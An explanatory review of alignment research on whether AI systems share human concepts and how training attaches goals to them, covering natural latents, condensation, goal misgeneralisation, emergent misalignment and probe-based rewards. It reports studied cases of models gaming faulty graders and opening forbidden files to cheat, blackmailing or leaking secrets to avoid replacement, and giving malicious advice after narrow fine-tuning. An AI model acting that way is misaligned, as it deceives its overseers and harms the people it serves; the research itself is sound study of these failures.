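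| Candidate | Uncertainty left by the worse handful | Bits one handful still reveals about the other |
|---|---|---|
| "These objects are paperclips" | 0 | 3 |
| "This machine makes clips of such a shape" | 0 | 0 |
| The exact contents of the top handful | large | 0 |

The shape of clip that a machine makes is a natural latent for a bin of its clips. The broader fact that the objects are paperclips is redundant, since any handful reveals it, but it doesn't mediate between handfuls. Someone who knows only that the bin contains paperclips can still learn from the top handful which of eight shapes to expect at the bottom, gaining three bits of information.

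"Paperclip" carries over to the AI in one sense, because the first theorem requires only redundancy. Any variable that explains the connection between the handfuls also determines whether they are paperclips. But it also determines whether the machine has an even number, and the same is true for all 32,767 ways to sort the 16 machines into two groups. An AI that tracks machine numbers has enough information to answer every question about paperclips, but it may never have grouped the eight paperclip machines together.

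"These objects are paperclips" becomes a natural latent if the factory mixes its stock. Suppose each bin contains either a thorough mix of paperclips from all eight paperclip machines or a thorough mix of hairpins from all eight hairpin machines. The only thing you can then learn about the bottom handful from the top one is whether the objects are paperclips or hairpins.

Redundancy can also fail when the evidence is poor. Suppose the AI sees the mixed bins only through blurry photographs, each of which independently indicates the right kind of object 90% of the time. One photograph from each end of the bin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit fact, so "paperclip" is far from redundant. Five from each end leave only 0.04 bits. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping many weak observations into two large ones, which usually gives much better bounds.

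"Clips of such a shape" can also fail to mediate. If all the clips in a bin come from one spool of rusty wire, the handfuls share rust as well as shape. The owners could then use shape and spool together as their variable, as long as they can identify the spool from any handful. If a handful gives only partial evidence of the spool, they may not find a natural latent.

The guarantee is also an average over the bins the agents expect to see. Suppose one bin in a thousand contains objects that, given the AI's variables, are equally likely to be paperclips or not. This adds only a thousandth of a bit to the average uncertainty, so a small error bound doesn't rule it out. Paperclips made of a dozen atoms are much rarer than that, but they could become common if a machine started making them.

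### What the guarantee leaves open

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact about $X_1$ always matches some fact about $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are otherwise independent. Two blurry photographs, one from each end of the bin, share only trivial facts of this kind, because any combination of photographs is possible. Yet the photographs are connected, since they suggest the same kind of object 82% of the time.

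The agents must also divide the evidence in the same way. If the owners think in terms of handfuls, while the AI records only the total weight of the bin and how strongly a magnet pulls on it, they have no common pair of observations to which the theorem can be applied.

Small differences between the agents' predictions can do great harm, even though small errors in mediation and redundancy do little. Wentworth and Lorell had found this in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose there are two files of a million random bits each. The owners are nearly certain that the second file is a copy of the first, while the AI is nearly certain that the files are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion.

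The natural latent is the whole million-bit content of the file for the owners, but it is empty for the AI because almost nothing connects the files in its model. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, their predictions differ by at most 50 bits, which is very little next to a million. The example is extreme, and both agents would reach the same view as soon as they compared the files. But it shows that an AI's predicting nearly as well as we do does not guarantee that its concepts match ours.

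The largest gap comes from the case that made redundancy necessary. An AI that simply stores the top handful satisfies all of Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions. Someone could compute "paperclip" from what it stores, but the AI may have no separate state for it. The theorem then guarantees only that the AI encodes the concept and doesn't limit how much computation the owners would need to extract it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

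### Charging for retrieval

Storing a raw observation is a poor way to organise information, because anyone who wants one fact has to fetch everything else too. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, turns this inefficiency into a mathematical criterion. In his review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski contrasts it with ordinary compression, which is meant only to shorten the whole record and can leave it an unreadable jumble.

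Demski explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions, and together the notebooks must contain the answers. Shelf space is unlimited, and the clerk can follow any instructions perfectly, however long they are. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

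Suppose the factory's desk answers questions about three bins. Either all three contain paperclips or all three contain hairpins, and the contents of each bin are steel or plastic independently of the others. With even odds throughout, that makes four bits of information. The structure is the same as in an example by Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, which uses three words on a shared topic. The table shows how many bits the clerk fetches under four filing systems:

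| Filing system | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bins 1 and 2 | Bins 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full notebook for each bin | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bin 1's full record shared, others' materials separate | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| "Paperclips or hairpins" shared, each material separate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last system is the best possible, since for each question the clerk fetches only as many bits as the answers contain. With a full notebook for each bin, the clerk fetches "paperclips" again for every bin in the question. The third system corresponds to the AI that stores a raw observation. It uses the record of bin 1 to explain what the bins have in common, so a visitor who asks only about bin 2 also gets the material of bin 1, which adds one bit.

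The theory depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If each visitor asked about only one bin, keeping a full notebook for each bin would work as well as the best system, and there would be no reason to record separately what the bins share.

The general formula includes one refinement. Demski's example is a notebook on fluid mechanics, which the clerk always fetches together with a more widely tagged one on differential equations. The first notebook therefore doesn't need to repeat anything in the second. Let $Y_A$ be the notebook tagged with the set of questions $A$, and let $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ be all the notebooks that have those tags and more. The cost of answering a set of questions $S$ is

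$$\sum_{A\cap S\neq\varnothing} H(Y_A\mid Y_{\supsetneq A})\ \ge\ H(X_S),$$

where $H(X_S)$ is the information in the answers. Eisenstat calls a filing system a *perfect condensation* if the two sides are equal for every set of questions. A perfect system is the best whatever visitors tend to ask, so nobody needs to know how common each combination is.

### When two filing systems match

Eisenstat's main theorem is that any two perfect condensations of the same answers correspond. For any set of questions, all the notebooks in one system tagged with at least those questions, taken together, determine the equivalent collection in the other, and vice versa. The systems may still divide this information differently between a notebook and the more widely tagged ones above it. A more general version of the theorem covers systems that are only nearly perfect.

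In the three-bin example, every perfect system must have a notebook that is tagged with all three bins and whose content is equivalent to "paperclips or hairpins". This guarantees something much closer to a representation of the concept than the earlier result did, because the notebook is distinct and the clerk uses it to answer questions about any of the bins. If the notebook wrongly contained "hairpins", the clerk would misdescribe all three bins, as one would expect of someone with that mistaken belief.

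Some sets of questions have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. Suppose a panel has three lamps, and the number lit is always even. Any one lamp is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but any two determine the third. If each lamp has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about all three needs three bits, although the answers contain only two. Sharing any notebook between lamps increases the number of bits needed to answer some question about a single lamp.

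In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a looser standard, *almost perfect condensation*. It requires that there are not too many latent variables, that you can work out each one from a large enough share of the observations it affects, and that the variables are connected only through broader ones they share. In one example, each observation is the sum of two rolls, from two different dice in a biased set. No single observation reveals a bias, but many together do, so the biases of the individual dice are the latent variables.

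If the variables within each of two such systems affect clearly different sets of observations, the variables of one system match those of the other one to one. Otherwise, a variable in one system may correspond only to a small group of variables in the other. For example, the position of a tree's trunk and the shape of a large branch affect many of the same points in a picture, so two viewers may divide the tree between "trunk" and "branch" differently.

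With this looser match, the factory's owners would find no single variable in the AI that stands for "paperclip", but a few variables together would determine it, which would still narrow the search considerably. Eisenstat can prove theorems of this kind but would like less artificial examples than the dice. Eisenstat also doubts that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, meet the standard.

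Demski raises two other doubts. Condensation ignores how much computation the clerk must do, so the clerk may have to work for a thousand years on a very short notebook. Demski also finds it hard to justify the rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, except by the theorems it makes possible. If clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch, it would be best to store a separate compressed answer to every possible combination of questions, and nothing would be shared. Demski suggests that counting the amount stored as well as the amount retrieved might solve this.

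### From notebooks to networks

Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good filing system. Kirchner tried using the retrieval cost to score concepts extracted from small language models, including GPT-2 small. The "questions" were the words at each position in a short passage. Kirchner took a few hundred features from a model's activity, turned each into an on/off variable, and tagged it with the positions of the words it correlated with. The score was the saving compared with storing every word separately.

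On artificial data with seven known shared facts, features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. They also did best on the openings of children's stories, where one feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But when the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared first in a list, they did far worse than the best method, principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions along which activity varies most.

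Identifying one word out of 50 takes 5.6 bits. The autoencoder's top four features each picked out a single word, so together they convey about 0.6 bits. The older method's features each responded to about a fifth of the words, so four of them could convey up to 2.9 bits. A system can therefore encode exactly which word it was given while the tool for reading its concepts splits that information into 50 parts.

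No method saved anything on random passages from the web. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of questions, which grouped the text by position, because such passages have nothing in common at fixed positions. Grouping the text by phrases or clauses might have revealed shared concepts.

Another test of tags used a small network trained on the three-word example. A probe could read the topic perfectly from the network. The topic correlates with all three words, but Kirchner concluded that only the predictions of the second and third would suffer without it, because the network has to predict the first word before it knows the topic. Because the theory uses correlation, it describes how best to organise the data, not which predictions the network uses each piece of information for.

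Kirchner did not test the theorem itself. A test would check whether two good filing systems taken from real networks contain the same concepts, for example by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing them.

### If nobody asks about paperclips

You can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting it in a notebook with every tag and giving each observation a notebook for whatever is left over. Condensation also covers many concepts of different breadth at once, including the details peculiar to a single observation. But it assumes that both agents organise their information efficiently, whereas Wentworth and Lorell allow the AI almost any variables that explain the connection between the observations.

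According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach treats concepts as too objective, as if there were one right way to describe the world, and is more interested in what agents can have in common without assuming there is one. But Demski adds that the current mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, since it also picks out a correct set of variables once someone has chosen the questions.

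Whether "paperclip" is one of the concepts depends on which questions are chosen. In the example of the 16 machines, each filling whole bins, suppose the only questions are about the top and bottom handfuls. The best filing system records the machine's identity, which takes four bits, in a shared notebook. The theory gives no reason to separate "paperclip or hairpin" from the rest of the notebook, because answering any question that uses part of the notebook requires all of it.

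Suppose the clerk must also answer whether an office supplier will accept the bin, and the supplier accepts all paperclips and no hairpins. The clerk needs only one of the four bits to answer. The best system therefore splits the notebook in two. One part records whether the bin holds paperclips or hairpins, and has tags for the two handfuls and the supplier. The other identifies the machine within its group of eight and has tags only for the handfuls. Wentworth and Lorell's theory gives a similar result if the two observations are a handful and the supplier's decision, because "paperclip" is then the natural latent between them.

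If the AI predicts only how much each bin weighs, neither theory guarantees that it has any information about paperclips. The owners and the AI agree on predictions about weight, so only concepts that explain weight have to carry over.

The owners could add such questions to the list by training the AI to predict the supplier's decisions. But if the supplier judges from photographs, as the factory's inspectors did, the new notebook may describe only what looks like a paperclip.

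## Training an objective onto a concept the model already has, 2022–2026

Most developers reward or demonstrate the behaviour they want and rely on training to connect the system's objective to the concept they have in mind, rather than finding that concept in the system and making the connection themselves. But training can also attach the objective to something else that earns the same reward, such as looking like a paperclip in the supplier's photographs.

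### Why examples leave the goal open

Suppose the AI can tell 20 kinds of object apart, and training rewards it for making some kinds and not others. Only twelve kinds come up in training, which leaves out eight, including the paperclip made of a dozen atoms. The AI could want or not want each of those eight, so $2^8$, or 256, different goals earn the same reward. More examples of the twelve kinds don't reduce that number.

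Bayes' rule expresses the same point. For two possible goals $A$ and $B$ and training data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

If both goals fit every training case equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at $P(A)/P(B)$, which represents how readily the system would learn one goal rather than the other. Training a neural network isn't an exact Bayesian calculation, but it is also more likely to produce some goals than others, depending on the network's design, the training method and the concepts the network already has.

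### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

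Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers didn't intend. The reward had been correct throughout, since only the coin earned points.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

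The remedy was a surprisingly small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent went for it far more often in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55% of the time, ignoring it in those levels loses less than 1% of the total reward, and that was apparently enough to change what the agent learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

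A little variety in training wasn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, where position gave no clue to the goal, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from something in the network or the training method. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on whether the person specifying the goal wanted lines or yellow things.

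A system can also come to value a means to its goal. In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests that each needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless. A factory AI trained during a wire shortage might hoard wire in the same way.

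Looking inside the CoinRun agent would not have given its designers a clear answer about its goal, because its two components had learned different objectives. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, and the actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. The critic gave its highest ratings near the wall at the end, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to its ratings. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and neither objective was tied to the coin.

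These experiments don't test what happens when a system already has the intended concept. The agent never had to distinguish "coin" from "right-hand end" in training, so it may never have formed a separate concept of a coin. Language models are a better test because they learn about coins, paperclips and fraud from text before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. This avoids the old timing problem, in which a machine has to be given a goal before it can understand a good one.

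### A concept that nobody named

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on 6,000 examples of requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

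According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broader misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. An assistant that slips bad code into a customer's program is harming the customer, even though showing the same code to a class would be helpful. Training seems to have attached the model's behaviour to a concept something like "assistant that harms people", which none of the examples mentioned.

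Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

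Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which is more surprising because a reward is only a single number, while a fine-tuning example contains a whole answer for the model to imitate. This suggested to them that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2.1 million directions. They built the dictionary from the model's activity on text from its original training, because they expected the relevant concepts to have formed there. They then:

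1. measured which directions became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers;
2. took the 1,000 best candidates and turned each one up to see how the model behaved;
3. kept the ten that controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly.

They named one of the ten the "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is evidence that the models use the feature and don't merely encode it. Another hint came from reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. Some of those trained to give wrong answers described themselves in these notes as having a "bad boy" persona or something similar.

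So the examples fitted at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be the kind of character who would do this", and the models learned something much closer to the broader one. In Bayesian terms, the models' existing concept of such a character gave the broader lesson a higher prior probability. But after fine-tuning on insecure code, training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. Bad training also didn't always cause broad misalignment, since models that learned to game the grading of real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

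Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, raised the possibility that narrow training on good behaviour might bring out a good character in a model, just as narrow training on bad behaviour can bring out a bad one. He called this "emergent alignment" in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised. Experiments in 2026 tested a similar idea.

### The same examples with different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of underdetermination in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others (cream cheese to Brie, for example). Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of the taste.

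Before this training, one copy read documents that attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other read documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents largely determined which value each copy acted on, but they had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

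Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model working as a company's email assistant discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. Two larger models misbehaved in 68% and 54% of cases. After training on documents about why an AI shouldn't cling to its own survival, and on simple conversations consistent with those documents, the rates fell to 5% and 7%. Neither step alone reduced them nearly as much. One of the models could get almost as low without the documents, but only with far more examples that included written reasoning.

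Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, made a similar comparison at Anthropic. They began with the obvious approach, which was to write thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and train Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did nothing wrong. They also tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The results, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, were:

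| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, responses that discuss the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more text | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The responses in the second row all showed the right behaviour but barely helped. They were consistent with a model avoiding blackmail because blackmail is wrong, because the model would be caught, or because it never noticed the opportunity. Adding the reasons removed much of this ambiguity. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model in those conversations never has to act.

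Good reasons in the advice seem to have mattered more to this result than the topic. In the last stage of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without this stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to its starting level.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

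Training directly on cases like the test also made the test less informative, because the score improved without the model becoming much safer. Its results in a broader audit of other situations did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The model trained on advice did best in the audit.

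This looks like good evidence that a designer can attach behaviour to a broad concept of ethical conduct that the model already has. But Kutasov and colleagues found signs that the attachment was incomplete. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. A model may therefore have an accurate concept of Claude's values without fully acting as if they were its own. Critics of the idea that understanding brings good motives had predicted such a gap before 2016.

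Anthropic's later assessment was less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the results from May are not typical of what happens when a developer trains a model to behave well. It doesn't contradict them, because they concern a few techniques that worked on particular tests of older models.

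### What is correct and what will pass

A model that understands its task may also understand how its trainers grade it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied models that learned to write programs while a deliberately incomplete set of tests determined their reward. A complete set, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

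In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The share that passed the complete tests reached 49% after about 100 training steps, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs passed the faulty grader but failed nearly all of the complete tests.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the model could distinguish solving the task from passing the grader. At each stage of training, they showed it a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and why. They also looked in its internal activity for directions that predicted how well it would answer. The model learned first to judge correctness, then to predict whether the grader would accept a program, and then to explain how a wrong program could pass. All three abilities appeared well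 before it began to cheat regularly.

The model's written reasoning changed too. At step 40, it defended 82% of a set of cheating programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended only 14% and identified 74% as wrong. So the model was writing programs it could identify as acceptable but incorrect, rather than simply mistaking cheating for the task.

Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward partway through training without telling the model. When they repaired some of the grader's faults, the model shifted to exploiting those that remained. Rewarding real correctness cut cheating from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to recognise what the faulty grader would accept hardly changed. When they brought the faulty grader back 80 steps later, regular cheating resumed after only 22 steps, compared with the 164 it took to develop the first time.

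During the honest period, the model's behaviour fitted two goals, "write correct programs" and "write whatever the current grader accepts". The quick relapse makes the second look more likely, but it isn't conclusive, because a model whose goal had changed would still have the ability to cheat and could relearn the habit faster than a model that had never cheated.

When Beigi and colleagues removed the directions for all three abilities at once, the rate of cheating fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding ability stayed almost intact, though more programs failed outright. The model therefore appears to use what these directions represent, but removing all three together doesn't show what the concept of correctness does by itself.

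Knowing that an action is wrong evidently doesn't stop a model from taking it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a starker example in a more capable model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often carried out a simulated cyberattack that it judged harmful to real people when the researchers asked it directly.

### More concepts, more candidates

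These results may mean that richer concepts make the intended goal easier to train. The CoinRun agent had to encounter coins in new places before it would pursue them. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in its own dilemmas after training on conversations about other people's. A model that already has a concept of honest conduct doesn't need an example of every way to be dishonest, as long as training selects that concept.

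On the other reading, a model with richer concepts can learn more goals that fit its training. The CoinRun agent could have learned to pursue a wall or a direction instead of the coin. A language model can also represent what its grader will accept, what a character called Claude would do, and what sounds right when someone asks. Each of these can agree with the intended goal in nearly every training case.

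The two readings are compatible. Most of the 256 goals in the factory example are arbitrary combinations, such as wanting dozen-atom paperclips and plastic spoons but not plastic paperclips. A system that already has good concepts is unlikely to learn those, because its concepts give it simpler goals that fit the same data. That leaves a shorter list of coherent goals, which helps a designer whose intended goal is on it. But the wrong goals on the list are coherent too, so a capable system can pursue them effectively.

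How much this matters depends on whether the designer can construct a case in which two goals lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin was enough in the first example, and including some red lines would have been enough in the yellow line example. The goal "do whatever earns the reward" is much harder to rule out. If the grader is right about a case, this goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour. If the grader is wrong, pursuing the unintended goal earns more reward. Adding more rewarded cases therefore can't rule it out.

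Wentworth's hope for alignment by default was that a system would learn the intended goal anyway, because the real concept is simpler than a model of the grader. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the concept was not simple enough, at least once the grader had faults that the model could find. The documents and reasoned advice of 2026 make the intended goal easier to learn instead of trying to exclude every alternative. Tests show that this can change behaviour a great deal, but they can't show which goal a model would pursue where its graders are reliably wrong. A model could also learn to satisfy a reward computed from its internal activity instead of its output.

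## Building the objective from an internal representation, 2026

If a model already has a good concept of a paperclip, its owners could compute the reward from that concept instead of from the supplier's photographs. They would find the internal state that stands for "paperclip" and reward outcomes that activate it. Unlike retargeting the search, this doesn't require finding and rewiring a search process inside the model, because training still connects the goal to the behaviour. Several groups tried versions of this on language models in 2026.

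### From a concept to a reward

The owners first need a candidate state. They can train a probe if they have labelled examples, or look through the features of a sparse autoencoder if they don't. A newer tool called a natural language autoencoder describes a model's activity in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. One model turns a snapshot of activity into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The rebuilt snapshots captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

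In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activity and added the difference to the model's own. Odd answers became much more common, so the model was apparently using the information about the reward found in the descriptions. With a tool like this, the factory's owners might learn whether their AI's state means "paperclip" or "looks like a paperclip in a photograph", even if they hadn't thought of the second possibility.

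The descriptions also contain many false details. One description, generated from a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the rebuilt activity is the state of a network that has just read a description, not the state being explained. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their tests improved early in training but that some later got worse. For now, the descriptions are more useful for suggesting what a state might mean than for establishing what it does mean.

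To check that the model uses the candidate representation, the owners must then alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check for networks that predict legal moves in Othello. These networks often record a square as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white, so someone who looked only for black and white might miss the categories the network uses.

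Turning the reading into a reward is simple. If $r$ is the ordinary reward and $s$ is the reading for an unwanted concept such as cheating, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reading counts. For a wanted concept the sign is plus.

Where the reading comes from matters more. If it comes from the model being trained, training may be able to adjust the activity behind the reading directly, without improving the behaviour. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Experiments have since found that a probe fitted before such training tends to be less reliable afterwards, especially when training can adjust that activity directly. The alternative is to give the model's output to a frozen copy, whose weights never change, and take the reading there, so that the model can raise its reward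 only by changing its output.

Steven Byrnes, who had earlier proposed building an AI with separate components for modelling the world and judging plans, thinks human brains do something similar. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he points out that people react to believing a distant friend is suffering, as well as to seeing it, so some part of the brain's reward system must respond to the contents of a learned world model. On his account, this works because prediction errors shape beliefs while rewards shape desires, so the reward doesn't directly corrupt the beliefs it depends on. He adds that if a plan to deceive people happens to go undetected, the AI will still learn to repeat it. Language models also don't separate beliefs from desires this way, and a frozen copy of the model is only a rough substitute.

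### Rewarding a model for true claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, give a reason to expect useful concepts inside a model. Training a model to predict its data well encourages it to represent the latent variables behind the data, because those variables explain how parts of the data are related. This argument is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Like the theorems about competent agents, it doesn't guarantee that each latent variable has a distinct state.

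Prasad and colleagues tested the idea on hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and asked it about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked each claim as supported or not. These verdicts served to train probes on Gemma's activity:

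- one finds where each factual claim begins and ends;
- one estimates whether the claim is false;
- two judge Gemma's attempts to put it right, one for retractions and one for corrections.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. The last two probes read from a frozen copy of the original Gemma and supply part of the reward. Another part requires the response to be legible and on topic.

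The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Another 13 came from Gemma correcting false claims, and only 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims without help. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, an untrained Gemma produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. Much of the benefit therefore came from the monitoring and corrections rather than from a change in what the model pursues.

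Without the monitoring, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, almost exactly as many as before training, so it didn't reduce false claims by making fewer claims overall. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Using the probes to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. When Gemma generated 256 possible responses to a flagged claim, choosing by the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to grade them in words, so its internal activity evidently contained a better judgement of the responses than its written grades did.

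However, the probes learned from Gemini's verdicts, just as a paperclip probe might learn from the supplier's verdicts, so they could have learned to detect "claims that Gemini accepts" instead of "true claims". Prasad and colleagues reply that their probes are too simple to learn much beyond what Gemma already represents, which leaves the probes fewer ways to fit a grader's quirks. Wentworth had hoped noisy data would have a similar effect. Since Gemini also did most of the final grading, the 58% can't show which the probes learned, though Prasad and colleagues checked many of the verdicts by hand.

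### A permitted solution and a forbidden one

A more direct test is to give a model two ways to earn the same reward and check whether an internal reading can determine which one it learns. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target, but the target is always the lowest number in the range, so the model can learn to solve the puzzle honestly. The target is also in a file that the prompt forbids the model to open.

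One version of the reading came from a probe trained to tell forbidden file requests from permitted ones. Another came from the average difference in activity between honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. Fel and colleagues took the highest reading in each attempt, compared it with the readings from other attempts, and subtracted the result from the reward. They then tested the models, without further training, on chess puzzles where a forbidden file contained the best move.

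| Training on number puzzles | Opened the file (numbers) | Solved honestly (numbers) | Opened the file (chess) | Solved honestly (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Reading from the model in training | almost never | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Reading from a frozen model | almost never | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

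The model learned to cheat within about ten updates of ordinary training. Subtracting a reading along a random direction made no difference, so the particular concept mattered. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one run out of three.

The frozen reading did best at chess, but it came from a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B. Its advantage may have come from a better concept of cheating rather than from being frozen. The chess task also closely resembles the number puzzles, since both involve a forbidden file containing the answer. A model could therefore pass by learning only to avoid such files, without learning not to cheat in general.

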